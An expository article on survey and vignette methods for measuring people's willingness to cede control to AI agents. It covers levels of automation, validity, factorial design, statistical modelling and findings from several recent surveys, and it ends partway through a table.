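# Measuring Willingness to Cede Control to AI Agents with Hypothetical Scenarios: Validity, Framing and Order Effects

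## What it means to cede control, and how a questionnaire asks about it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions toward a goal, rather than only giving advice. Agents book travel, write and run software, and operate equipment. They often share a task with people who depend on what they do, which researchers call human-AI teaming. Sometimes the agent and the person disagree about what to do, and only one decision can take effect. A person cedes control by letting the agent's decision take effect when they could have decided otherwise. Psychologists, survey researchers and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied how willing people are to do this. Much of their evidence comes from describing a situation in a few sentences and asking people what they would choose, which is cheap and quick.

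Here is an item of that kind. It is an invented example and comes from no actual survey.

> An AI agent at a water utility decides to shut a main valve. The duty operator disagrees. Would you let the agent's decision stand or override it?

The valve item is a vignette, a short written scenario about which the respondent makes a judgment or a choice. *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research* (Steiner, Atzmüller and Su, 2016) describes a vignette experiment as a set of such scenarios that the researcher varies systematically to elicit "beliefs, attitudes, or intended behaviors". If the researcher randomly varies several features to estimate the effect of each, the experiment is a factorial survey.

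The item is also a forced choice, meaning the respondent must pick one of the listed options, with no middle option and no "don't know". Survey methodologists sometimes use the term differently. In Smyth et al. (2006), a forced-choice question asks the respondent to answer yes or no to every entry in a list, instead of ticking the entries that apply.

A respondent's answer to a hypothetical scenario is a stated preference, meaning what they say they would choose, and it does not hand over any control. Revealed behaviour is what a person does when the choice takes effect. The two can differ even when the respondent is sincere.

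### What a tick might mean

A retired pump engineer answering the valve item might think the agent is probably right about the valve, but also that no utility should let software shut a main valve against the wishes of the person on duty. She might expect that if she were on duty herself, at night with an alarm sounding, she would give in and let the agent go ahead. In a real control room, she might override it after all. These responses don't contradict each other, because her trust in the agent, her view of what should be allowed, her prediction of her own behaviour and her actual behaviour are different things. The valve item allows her only one answer for all four.

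Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives the usual account of how trust relates to reliance. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something, and reliance as a behaviour. Lee and See connect the two with a chain taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust the agent and still override it because his employer would blame him if the city ran out of water, or distrust it and let the valve close because he is busy with two other alarms.

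Watching what someone does therefore does not settle what they think. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that a person who finds a machine trustworthy and a person who doesn't can make the same yes-or-no decision to rely on it. It also criticises many trust questionnaires for mixing questions about attitude with questions about intention. Behaviour is the right thing to measure if the question is what will happen to the valve, but it is a poor measure of trust.

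The view of what should be allowed is the easiest of these to confuse with the others, and here the wording of the question matters more than the wording of the scenario. Steiner and colleagues showed Austrian respondents descriptions of imaginary employees and asked what income would be fair and what income such an employee actually gets. The descriptions were identical, so only the question determined whether respondents gave a moral judgement or a guess about the labour market. The wording of the valve item has the same effect. "Is the agent probably right?" measures trust, "Should the utility allow an agent to do this?" measures views on permission, and "You are the duty operator. What would you do?" calls for a prediction. "Which do you choose?" can be read in any of these ways, and different respondents will presumably read it differently.

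### Ways of ceding control

People can hand control to a machine by quite different routes, and a willingness to take one need not carry over to another.

The mildest way to cede control is to follow advice. The agent recommends shutting the valve, and the operator is persuaded and shuts it. Most research on human reliance on AI studies this arrangement, in which the system advises and the person decides. A utility can also delegate in advance, giving the agent authority over the valves months before an incident, without knowing which valve will be involved or when. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, regard this as a different act from taking advice, because the system may also plan and carry out the work. They suggest thinking of delegation as a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. For example, a utility could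 let the agent drive the valve's motor but leave the final decision to the operator. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, likewise hold that delegation transfers authority and responsibility and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

Many respondents have never delegated in this sense. All 20 participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent that can send emails, write files and execute commands on its own. One of the study's research questions is whether users who are unhappy with an agent object to a mistake or to the agent exceeding its permission. The same question applies to the valve. A respondent who ticks "override it" may think the valve should stay open, or may think it should close but that the agent should not have made that decision.

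Control can also pass to a machine because nobody steps in. Lee and See describe how a navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground, though nobody on board had chosen to hand over control. Failing to intervene is hard to put into a questionnaire, because the question itself alerts respondents to the kind of problem the crew missed.

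Finally, a person may accept an agent that can override them. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls when it detects that the plane is about to hit the ground. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that the system is credited with saving multiple lives but may also make pilots complacent.

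The respondent's assigned role determines which of these the valve item measures. Respondents who let the agent's decision stand are yielding to the agent if they imagine being the duty operator, but approving of it overruling someone else if they imagine being a manager or a citizen. I suspect nothing in the item's short wording matters more than specifying this role, which is easy to leave out.

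### Levels of automation

In all these cases control comes in degrees. Human factors researchers typically describe the degree by the level of automation, which the National Academies define as the amount of control or authority that the AI system has over a given task. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their scale has ten levels. At level one the human does everything without the computer's help. At level two the computer lists the options, at level three it narrows them down, and at level four it suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level seven it acts and then informs the human, at level eight it informs the human only on request, and at level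 nine only if it decides to. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the human.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a system can automate four kinds of function to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. At the water utility, sensors might read the pressure and a motor might turn the valve automatically, while the operator still decides whether to turn it.

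The valve item's two answers are coarse compared with this scale. At level five, "override it" means withholding approval from an agent that cannot act alone. At level six it means using a veto before the time runs out, and at level seven it means reopening a valve that has already closed. At level ten, overriding is impossible. A respondent content with a thirty-second veto and one who wants a human to approve every valve movement can both tick "override it", so the percentage who do so does not measure how much control people want to keep.

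Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a newer scale with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way of taking control directly. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. So a respondent can rate an agent as highly competent and still want it to have little autonomy.

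Critics object that such scales lack a scientific basis and rest on the assumptions that the division of labour is fixed and that people and machines are interchangeable. According to the National Academies' summary, defenders reply that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and can change from moment to moment. That defence is good enough for interpreting a questionnaire, because the scale only has to show how many different arrangements one answer can cover.

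### Four kinds of validity

Whether an answer supports the conclusion that a researcher draws from it is a question of validity, and it has several parts.

Construct validity is the degree to which an item measures what the researcher intends. Suppose most people choose "override it" because they picture a neighbourhood without water, and would do the same if a human colleague wanted to shut the valve. The item then measures worry about losing water much more than willingness to cede control to AI. Steiner and colleagues tested construct validity by comparing the gender pay gap in their respondents' estimates of actual income with the gap in Austrian register data. Similarly, a valve questionnaire could also ask what utilities currently allow, since researchers can check the answers.

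Internal validity concerns cause and effect within the study. Suppose respondents are randomly assigned to read either that the valve can reopen within a minute or that reopening takes a day. If more people override in the day-long version, the stated reopening time caused the difference. If the day-long version also mentions a hospital downstream, nobody can tell which detail caused it. Steiner and colleagues realised only after their study that they had made a similar mistake. They had tied each surname to one occupation, and some of the names, such as Weber (weaver) and Schmidt (smith), themselves suggest trades. They judged the effect negligible.

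A result has external validity if it holds for other people, settings and measures. Online volunteers may answer the valve item differently from control-room staff, and either group may answer differently about a drug pump. Random sampling helps researchers generalize to the population they sampled, but not to other populations or from valves to drug pumps.

Predictive validity is the degree to which an answer forecasts later behaviour. To test it, a researcher could give operators the valve item in spring and put them in a simulator in autumn, with an agent about to shut a valve. Research on trust scales gives a rough idea of what to expect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, so it explained about 18% of the variation in that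 tendency. Among dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how strongly they relied on the AI's advice. *Humans vs. Robots* found no relation between trust scores and how much people used a robot's pointing cues. These results are a reason not to assume that the valve item predicts behaviour well, but they can't be used to estimate how well it does, because the studies used scales rather than a forced choice and the machines gave advice or cues rather than acting on their own.

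### Who needs the answer

Designers of human-AI teams have to decide in advance how to handle disagreements. They can require human approval, allow a human veto, or let the agent act and report. People who cede control too easily repeat the mistake of the crew of the *Royal Majesty*. People who cede it too reluctantly lose the benefits of a good system, as in the paper mills that Lee and See mention, where some operators rejected the automated controllers. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call these two failures over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). By that standard, whether a high share of "let the agent's decision stand" answers is good or bad depends on whether the agent was right, which the valve item doesn't specify.

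Vehicle regulation already relies on the driving-automation levels of the engineering body SAE, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies the five roles of Feng and colleagues to AI agents, with stricter controls at higher levels. Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates of an agent's autonomy. Rule-makers deciding whether an agent may ever shut a main valve against an operator's wishes have good reason to ask the public what should be allowed, and a questionnaire can ask that directly. If they write a rule that the operator may always override the agent, they also need to know whether operators do so when the agent is wrong, because otherwise the rule does not protect the water supply. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that complete control is out of reach in open-ended environments, and that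 understanding how people respond to AI agents gives more meaningful control than supervision requirements alone.

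## How a scenario questionnaire is built and analysed

The valve item leaves out what the valve feeds and how often the agent has been right, so each respondent assumes something different. A factorial survey version would state these details and vary them.

### Choosing the features

Suppose the researcher picks five features of the valve scene, each with two or three levels.

| Feature | Levels |
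| --- | --- |
| Agent's role | needs your approval to shut the valve; will shut it unless you veto; has already shut it and is reporting to you |
| Stakes | some warehouses lose water; a hospital loses water |
| Reversibility | reopening takes a minute; reopening takes a day |
| Track record | right in 95 of its last 100 alarms; right in 70 of 100; installed last week, no record |
| Time limit | you have thirty minutes to decide; you have thirty seconds |

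Each combination makes one vignette, so there are 3 x 2 x 2 x 3 x 2 = 72. One of them reads:

> You are the duty operator at a water utility. An AI agent has detected a burst pipe and will shut a main valve unless you veto its decision within thirty seconds. You disagree with the decision. Shutting the valve would cut off a hospital, and reopening it takes a day. The agent was right in 95 of its last 100 alarms. Do you let its decision stand or override it?

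A factorial survey measures only the effect of moving between the levels it includes, so the choice of levels matters as much as the choice of features. If the three track records were 95, 94 and 93 out of 100, respondents would probably ignore the differences, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that people don't care whether an agent is reliable.

Some combinations make little sense. If the agent has already shut the valve and reopening takes a day, a thirty-second deadline serves no purpose. Deleting that combination removes six vignettes (two stakes times three track records) and leaves 66. Of the 18 remaining vignettes in which the agent has already acted, only six have the day-long reopening, compared with half for each of the other two roles. A simple comparison of the percentages for the three roles would therefore also reflect differences in reversibility. Steiner and colleagues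 had a worse version of this problem when they tied surnames to occupations. Here a statistical model can still separate role from reversibility, because both reopening times occur with every role. For simplicity, the calculations below keep all 72 vignettes.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked US patients about an imaginary smartwatch that uses AI to detect an irregular heart rhythm. They varied eight pieces of information on the watch's label, with two versions of each, which gives 256 possible labels. They used 32 of these in each of two experiments, a selection known as a fractional factorial design. In the second experiment, the 32 labels allowed them to separate the effect of each piece of information from the joint effect of any two, but not to separate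 all the joint effects from each other. This could be a serious problem in the valve example, because a researcher who expects reversibility to matter mainly when a hospital is at stake is interested in a joint effect. That researcher would do better to keep the full set or to choose a fraction that separates this joint effect from the others.

### Piloting and checks

Before the main study, researchers try the vignettes on a few people. Zhu and colleagues held video interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with four participants, who answered the questions aloud and explained each piece of information in their own words. After revising the questionnaire, they ran it online with 30 more people. Interviews like these would probably reveal problems with the valve item that its writer had missed. Some respondents might not know, for example, that an unattended burst main can flood a street, and would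 think that only shutting the valve is dangerous.

A larger pilot can also test whether people can imagine themselves in the scene. For *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) wrote vignettes about visits to an eye doctor who sometimes uses AI. They piloted these with 380 people and invited suggestions for making the scenes more immersive. In response, they described the consultations in more detail and added three pictures to each one. Another 50 people rated candidate pictures beforehand so that the researchers could choose ones with similar emotional effect. Two ophthalmologists reviewed the text. The vignettes use the first person and take place in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a new clinic, to keep respondents' feelings about their own doctors from affecting the answers.

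In the first of the two main studies, respondents rated the realism of the scenes between 5.50 and 5.62 on a seven-point scale, which is good evidence that people could imagine the situations. The ratings don't show whether the pictures helped, since nobody in the main study read a plainer version for comparison.

A questionnaire can include an attention check, which tests whether respondents are reading at all, and a manipulation check, which tests whether they noticed the feature the researcher varied. Schaffernak and colleagues asked at the end whether the doctor had used no AI, AI for visual support only, or AI that also helped with the diagnosis, and respondents could not go back to the text. Putting the question at the end was sensible because asking earlier would have revealed what the study was about. Zhu and colleagues mixed two validity-check tasks in with their 16 real choices.

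Dropping everyone who fails a manipulation check can undo the randomisation. Suppose the thirty-second deadline is more memorable than the thirty-minute one. More people in the thirty-minute group will fail to recall their deadline, so dropping them removes inattentive readers from that group while leaving similar readers in the other. The groups are then no longer comparable, and a difference between them may have nothing to do with the deadline. It is safer to report the result for everyone first.

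### Who sees which vignettes

Seventy-two versions of the same story are too many for one respondent, so the researcher might give each person nine, drawn at random or from one of eight prepared sets, and shuffle their order. With 300 respondents this yields 2,700 answers, an average of 37.5 per vignette. That is too few to measure any single vignette well, since the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. But the researcher rarely needs estimates for single vignettes. Half of the 2,700 answers concern a hospital and half concern warehouses, and the same answers also divide into three roles, two reopening times and so on. Each answer contributes to the estimate for every feature, which is the main attraction of a factorial design.

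Giving each person several levels of a feature is a within-subjects design. In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one level, and the researcher compares different people. The choice affects precision, and it can also change the answers. A respondent who reads nine valve stories soon notices that only some of them mention a hospital, may guess that the researcher is interested in it, and may react to it more strongly than someone who reads about a hospital once. Early answers can also influence later ones, so researchers shuffle the order.

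Schaffernak and colleagues combined the two designs. Each respondent read four consultations that differed in illness and setting, but the doctor used AI in the same way in all four. The researchers wanted to hide the comparison they cared about so that respondents would not adjust their answers to fit it. In the first study, with 489 people, average trust in the medical decision was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of an image and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Average willingness to follow the doctor's advice was 5.62 and 5.42 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking only about trust would have missed the possibility that the type of AI use affects people's intention to act less than it affects their trust.

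For the valve item, a similar compromise would be to keep the agent's role the same for each respondent and vary the other four features across the scenarios that respondent sees, because the role is the feature most likely to reveal the study's purpose.

### The model

Each answer to the valve item has two possible values. Score it 1 if the respondent lets the agent's decision stand and 0 if they override it. The usual model for such answers is a logistic regression, here with an extra term for the person:

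ln( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = β₀ + β₁Vᵢⱼ + β₂Aᵢⱼ + β₃Hᵢⱼ + β₄Dᵢⱼ + β₅Mᵢⱼ + β₆Nᵢⱼ + β₇Tᵢⱼ + uᵢ

- i is the respondent (1 to 300) and j is the vignette in that respondent's set (1 to 9).
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that respondent i lets the agent's decision stand in vignette j. The fraction pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) is the odds, and ln is the natural logarithm. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so the right-hand side can be a plain sum.
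- The capital letters are switches that equal 1 if the vignette has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. V means that the operator has a veto, A that the agent has already acted, H that a hospital is at stake, D that reopening takes a day, M that the agent was right in 70 of 100 alarms, N that it has no record, and T that the operator has thirty seconds.
- β₀ is the log-odds when every switch is 0. That is the vignette in which the agent needs approval, warehouses are at stake, reopening takes a minute, the agent was right 95 times in 100 and the operator has thirty minutes.
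- β₁ to β₇ are the changes in log-odds that each switch brings about, with the others held fixed. A feature with three levels needs two switches, because the third level is the baseline.
- uᵢ is respondent i's general leaning towards or away from letting agents have their way. The model does not estimate 300 unrelated leanings. It assumes that they come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and estimates σ. This is what statisticians mean by a random effect.

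As an invented example, let β₀ be 0.4 and β₃, the coefficient for the hospital, be −0.8. A respondent with an average leaning (uᵢ = 0) has a 60% probability of letting the decision stand when warehouses are at stake and a 40% probability when a hospital is. For a respondent who leans strongly towards the agent (uᵢ = 1.3), the probabilities are 85% and 71%. The same coefficient therefore lowers the probability by 20 percentage points for the first respondent and by 14 for the second.

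Zhu and colleagues, who fitted a model of this kind with an intercept for each respondent, therefore converted their coefficients into average changes in probability. Telling patients that the device had regulatory approval had the largest effect on trust. It raised the probability that they would trust the device more than the alternative by 19.3 percentage points, and the probability that they would prefer to use it by 13.3 points. Telling them that a health care provider checks the results had the largest effect on preference for use, raising that probability by 17.9 points and the probability of greater trust by 15.5 points.

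Two changes to the model are common. To test whether reversibility matters more when a hospital is at stake, the researcher adds a term for the product of H and D. If respondents choose among several ordered degrees of autonomy instead of two options, an ordinal version of the model replaces the single probability with the probability of reaching each successive degree. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) is a recent example, with 1,476 answers from 448 software developers about how much autonomy they would accept from AI on particular tasks. Developers with more AI experience and a higher tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, and developers who identified more with a task accepted less. Years of software development experience did not predict the answer.

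### What repeated answers are worth

The 2,700 answers to the valve questionnaire come from 300 people, who gave nine answers each, and answers from the same person are more alike than answers from different people. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people. It is 0 when two answers from the same person are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 when each person gives the same answer all nine times.

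The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an overall percentage. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the intraclass correlation. With nine answers per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 3. Dividing the 2,700 answers by 3 gives 900, so the overall percentage of "let it stand" answers is about as precise as if 900 different people had answered once each. If the true figure is near 50%, the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the clustering is ignored.

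Giving each person more vignettes soon adds little precision. If 300 people each answered 18, their 5,400 answers would be about as precise as 1,030 independent ones. However many vignettes each person answered, this figure could not exceed 1,200, which is 300 divided by the intraclass correlation of 0.25. Giving nine vignettes each to 600 people would also produce 5,400 answers, but they would be as precise as 1,800 independent ones.

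Clustering does not widen the margin of error when the comparison is made within each person. Suppose half of the respondents saw only the hospital version and the other half only the warehouse version. Clustering would then have its full effect on the margin of error, because one half might by chance contain more people who dislike taking orders from software. The margin on the difference between the versions would be about 6.5 points. If each respondent instead saw roughly as many hospitals as warehouses, that dislike would lower the percentages for both versions equally and drop out of the difference. The margin would fall to about 3.3 points, which is slightly smaller than 2,700 independent answers would give. A between-subjects study would need four times as many people to match it.

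This gain depends on the hospital affecting everyone in much the same way. If it sways some people strongly and others not at all, those differences do not cancel, and the model needs a second random effect to allow for them. One questionnaire can therefore be used to estimate a hospital's effect on overriding fairly precisely, but it gives a much rougher estimate of the share of people who would override.

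### Two questionnaires about AI autonomy

*Adapt and Overcome* examines AI agents that change their own level of autonomy as work goes on. In a factorial survey, 103 people responded to ten vignettes about an AI teammate's autonomy during incident response, the work of containing and repairing an emergency such as a cyberattack. The researchers then interviewed 22 of them. Incident response teams work in cycles, and the researchers concluded that the cycle can determine how much autonomy the agent has at each point. Designers can set the level in advance when the team follows formal procedures and its tasks are predictable, but people have to keep a closer watch when tasks are unpredictable. The researchers also concluded that agents should adapt dynamically, as human teammates do.

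The interviews could explore how an adaptive agent's changes over time affect a team, which vignettes do badly because each describes a single moment. An interviewer can ask how a change of autonomy in the middle of an incident would affect the team's performance and cohesion, and can follow up on the reply. Twenty-two interviews are plenty for finding out why people answer as they do, but not for estimating how many share each reason. The survey itself is small. If all 103 people answered all ten vignettes, there were 1,030 answers. With the intraclass correlation from the valve example, an overall percentage based on them would be about as precise as one based on 317 independent answers.

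The bigger reservation is that participants judged a teammate they had only read about. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) cites this line of work among human-AI teaming frameworks that often rely on survey preferences or research on all-human teams. Researchers have seldom tested those frameworks in settings where people and AI act independently in the same workspace.

The second questionnaire is far larger. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, put a vignette experiment into the DeZIM.panel, a general population survey in Germany, between December 2023 and February 2024. They analysed the answers of 3,030 people. The scene was a municipal hospital that uses AI to relieve its doctors, and it varied in four respects:

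- Autonomy: either the AI collaborates with doctors, who make the decisions and tell the patients, or it makes decisions independently and tells the patients itself.
- Costs: over ten years they halve, stay roughly the same or double.
- Reliability: compared with doctors, the AI makes wrong decisions more often, less often or just as often.
- Transparency: doctors can trace what the AI does and monitor it constantly, can do so partly and from time to time, or cannot trace it and do not monitor it.

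That makes 2 x 3 x 3 x 3 = 54 scenarios, each given to 56 people on average. Every respondent read one vignette about diagnosis and one about treatment, in random order. After each, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they favoured or opposed using the AI, how risky it was for patients, and how likely they would be to receive care tailored to them. Because each person read only one vignette per area, Kühne and colleagues could analyse the areas separately with ordinary linear regression, without a random effect for the person.

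Opinion was lukewarm, with averages between 4.2 and 4.4 on a scale where 7 is the most negative answer. Opposition to using the AI in diagnosis rose by 0.41 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation, when the AI decided independently. It was 0.78 points higher for an AI that erred more often than doctors than for one that erred equally often, and 0.86 points higher for an AI that doctors could not trace and did not monitor than for one they could trace and monitored constantly. Reliability accounted for up to 10.5% of the variation in answers, and autonomy for at most 1.3%.

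This does not show that Germans hardly mind handing medical decisions to a machine. The share of variation that a feature explains depends on how far apart its levels are, and "makes wrong decisions more often" is a stark level. The autonomy feature changes both who decides and who talks to the patient, so the 0.41 may partly reflect a dislike of hearing a diagnosis from a computer. The third level of transparency also removes human monitoring, which many people would regard as part of control. In the terms of the valve item, someone who objects to an unmonitored agent is objecting to its authority as well as its opacity.

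The main question asks whether respondents favour a hospital's use of the AI, so it measures what people think should be allowed. Respondents did not have to decide whether to accept a particular diagnosis that they or their doctor disagreed with. Answers to the three questions were also very strongly correlated, which Kühne and colleagues interpret as a sign that people have one general attitude to AI in hospitals. Respondents may equally have formed a quick impression of the scene and given all three questions similar ratings.

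### Who is answering

The DeZIM.panel is a probability sample, meaning its organisers draw people at random from the population rather than relying on volunteers. This is unusual in the field. Zhu and colleagues recruited from a US registry of people willing to take part in health research, and 78% of those who stated their education had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants in the first main study by Schaffernak and colleagues were employees studying part-time at a German university.

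Random assignment works in any of these samples, but the effects may differ in size in other groups. In the hospital experiment, people with little formal education generally reacted less to the features than people with more, although the least educated group had only 225 people. If that holds more widely, a study of volunteers with degrees will overstate how much the details of a scenario sway the public.

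Respondents who answer at random pull every percentage towards 50% and make the effects of scenario features look smaller than they are, but they do not create false effects. Suppose 70% of attentive people would let the agent's decision stand when warehouses are at stake, and 50% would when a hospital is. If one respondent in five ticks a box at random, the survey will show 66% and 50%, and the effect will shrink from 20 points to 16.

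Answers written by a language model are harder to reason about. A respondent can paste the valve scenario into a chatbot and copy the reply, or let an agent complete the whole questionnaire. Attention checks offer little protection, because they are designed to catch people who don't read, and a model processes all the text. Forced choices are especially vulnerable, since a tick in one of two boxes doesn't show who made it. The incentive varies with the panel. People paid for each questionnaire gain by automating, while members of the DeZIM.panel receive €10 a year. Unlike random ticks, model answers may all be biased in the same direction. If models fill in a tenth of the questionnaires and always choose to override, a true override rate of 60% will be measured as 64%.

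Some researchers deliberately use models as respondents because they are cheap and don't get tired. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested whether this is wise by running two well-known studies of algorithm aversion on eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in mid-2024. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely less on a machine than on a person who performs comparably.

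In the first study, each of the eight models rated its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as piloting a plane or recommending music. All of them trusted the human more on average, by between 5 and 31 points, which agreed fairly well with the human participants' answers in the original study. In the second study, the models saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the better predictor in half of the trials, so an unbiased bettor would have backed the algorithm half the time. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models backed it in 69.9% of trials. Even for heart disease, where they favoured it least, they chose it in 52.8% of trials and the human in 34.6%.

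A researcher who had used these models in place of people and asked only about trust would have reported a familiar human pattern, whereas the bets would have shown the opposite. A model neither gains nor loses money on these bets, and Bo and colleagues describe the set-up as an approximation to revealed preference. They were therefore comparing two ways of asking, which is the comparison that matters for anyone who wants a model to fill in questionnaires.

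In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both studies with six newer models, and the pattern changed. On average the newer models rated humans and algorithms about equally, and they rated the algorithm higher more often than the older models had. They were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and their bets showed only a weak preference for algorithms. The gap between ratings and bets slightly reversed. Bo and colleagues point out that newer models may be worse stand-ins for people because they show fewer human biases.

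Sample size is also a problem. Bo and colleagues put each trust question to each model 100 times, which is a good way to learn about that model. But by the logic of the design effect, this produces one respondent who has answered 100 times, so it lacks the variation between people that the term uᵢ describes for the valve questionnaire. Models may help spot ambiguous sentences in a vignette before a survey, but they cannot supply the percentage of operators who would override the agent.

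## What surveys report, and how the answers on offer shape the result

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026 for their account of delegation. They recruited people first through their own networks and then through the online panel Prolific, and paid each person $10. All respondents had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 short task descriptions, five for each of nine areas of life. Each respondent judged nine tasks, one drawn at random from each area, which gave 2,601 judgements.

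### Which tasks people would hand over

Respondents had to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, and then answer "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The answer was "none" in 16.0% of judgements, "a little" in 17.7%, "a moderate amount" in 25.6%, "a lot" in 25.8% and "the entire amount" in 15.0%. Scoring these answers from 0 to 4 gives an average for each area.

| Area of life | One of its five tasks | Average (0 to 4) |
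| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | drafting messages and emails | 2.37 |
| Learning | making flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 |
| Household | adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
| Creative work | drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
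| Mental health | writing a journal | 1.51 |

Mental health differed most from the other areas, with "none" making up 31.8% of its answers. The averages for the other eight areas were within half a point of each other. People also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Personal finance ranked in the middle, but it had the second-highest share of "none" (18.7%) and the third-highest share of "the entire amount" (17.0%). Some people seem happy for an agent to manage their money, while others won't give it any control. Rankings of single tasks would be rough, since each task had fewer than 60 answers on average. Everyone also went through the nine areas in the same order, which may have affected the results a little.

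People who wanted at least some AI involvement also described in their own words how the system should do the task. One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable replies into categories that could overlap. People asked for help or support in 66.2% of the replies, for the AI to do the job itself in 48.0%, and for both in 25.6%. Wheeler and colleagues call this pattern "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while the person stays involved, keeps watch or has the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

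That respondent was more explicit than most. Only 8.8% of replies clearly kept a right to review, approve or override. This probably understates how many people want the last word, because the question was about how the AI should do the task, and many people may have taken their own authority for granted. The 66.2% doesn't measure this either, since someone who wants help checking things hasn't said who decides. The survey is good evidence that people usually don't want AI to do everything, but weaker evidence about who they think should prevail in a disagreement.

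The respondents were also unusually keen on AI. About 62% viewed it positively and 54% used a language model at least daily, so a representative sample of the population would probably hand over less control.

A much larger survey produced quite different results for mental health. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected online in July and August 2023. Respondents could strongly disagree, somewhat disagree, somewhat agree or strongly agree with each of four statements, and the researchers counted both kinds of agreement as willingness to delegate. On average across countries, 75.7% would use an AI companion, 60.6% would talk to an AI service about a mental health problem, 49.8% would let an AI teach their child and 45.3% would let an AI doctor diagnose them.

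Mental health came last in the American survey and second in the international one. The wording of the mental health statement explains much of this difference. It mentions a chatbot and a "minor mental health challenge", and talking to a chatbot doesn't mean giving up any authority. The companion in the first statement is there "to support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like an assistant than a friend. Only the teacher and doctor statements begin with "I would let", and they drew the least agreement. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how much control each statement involves giving up, regardless of the role.

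Agreement with the doctor statement ranged from 25.6% to 71.3% across countries, and after adjustment for personal characteristics the most and least willing countries were still nearly 30 percentage points apart. Women were less willing than men in all four roles. Trust in online information was the strongest personal predictor of greater willingness. Yankouskaya and colleagues also found that a single general willingness to delegate described the four answers well. Some of these results may instead reflect acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they read. All four statements favour AI, so such a person would count as willing in every role. If acquiescence is more common in some countries, it will widen the gaps between them. Including a few statements worded against using AI would have helped to separate acquiescence from willingness.

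### Who should make the decision

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked more directly about authority. They surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Quotas and weights made both samples resemble the adult population. Respondents considered seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing someone for a job interview, stopping a therapy and releasing a prisoner.

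Respondents rated how acceptable each decision would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". Averaged over the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share answering "definitely acceptable" fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Average acceptance fell significantly for four of the decisions according to the caption of the paper's main chart, but for five according to the paper's text.

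They also picked the best way to make each decision from four arrangements.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
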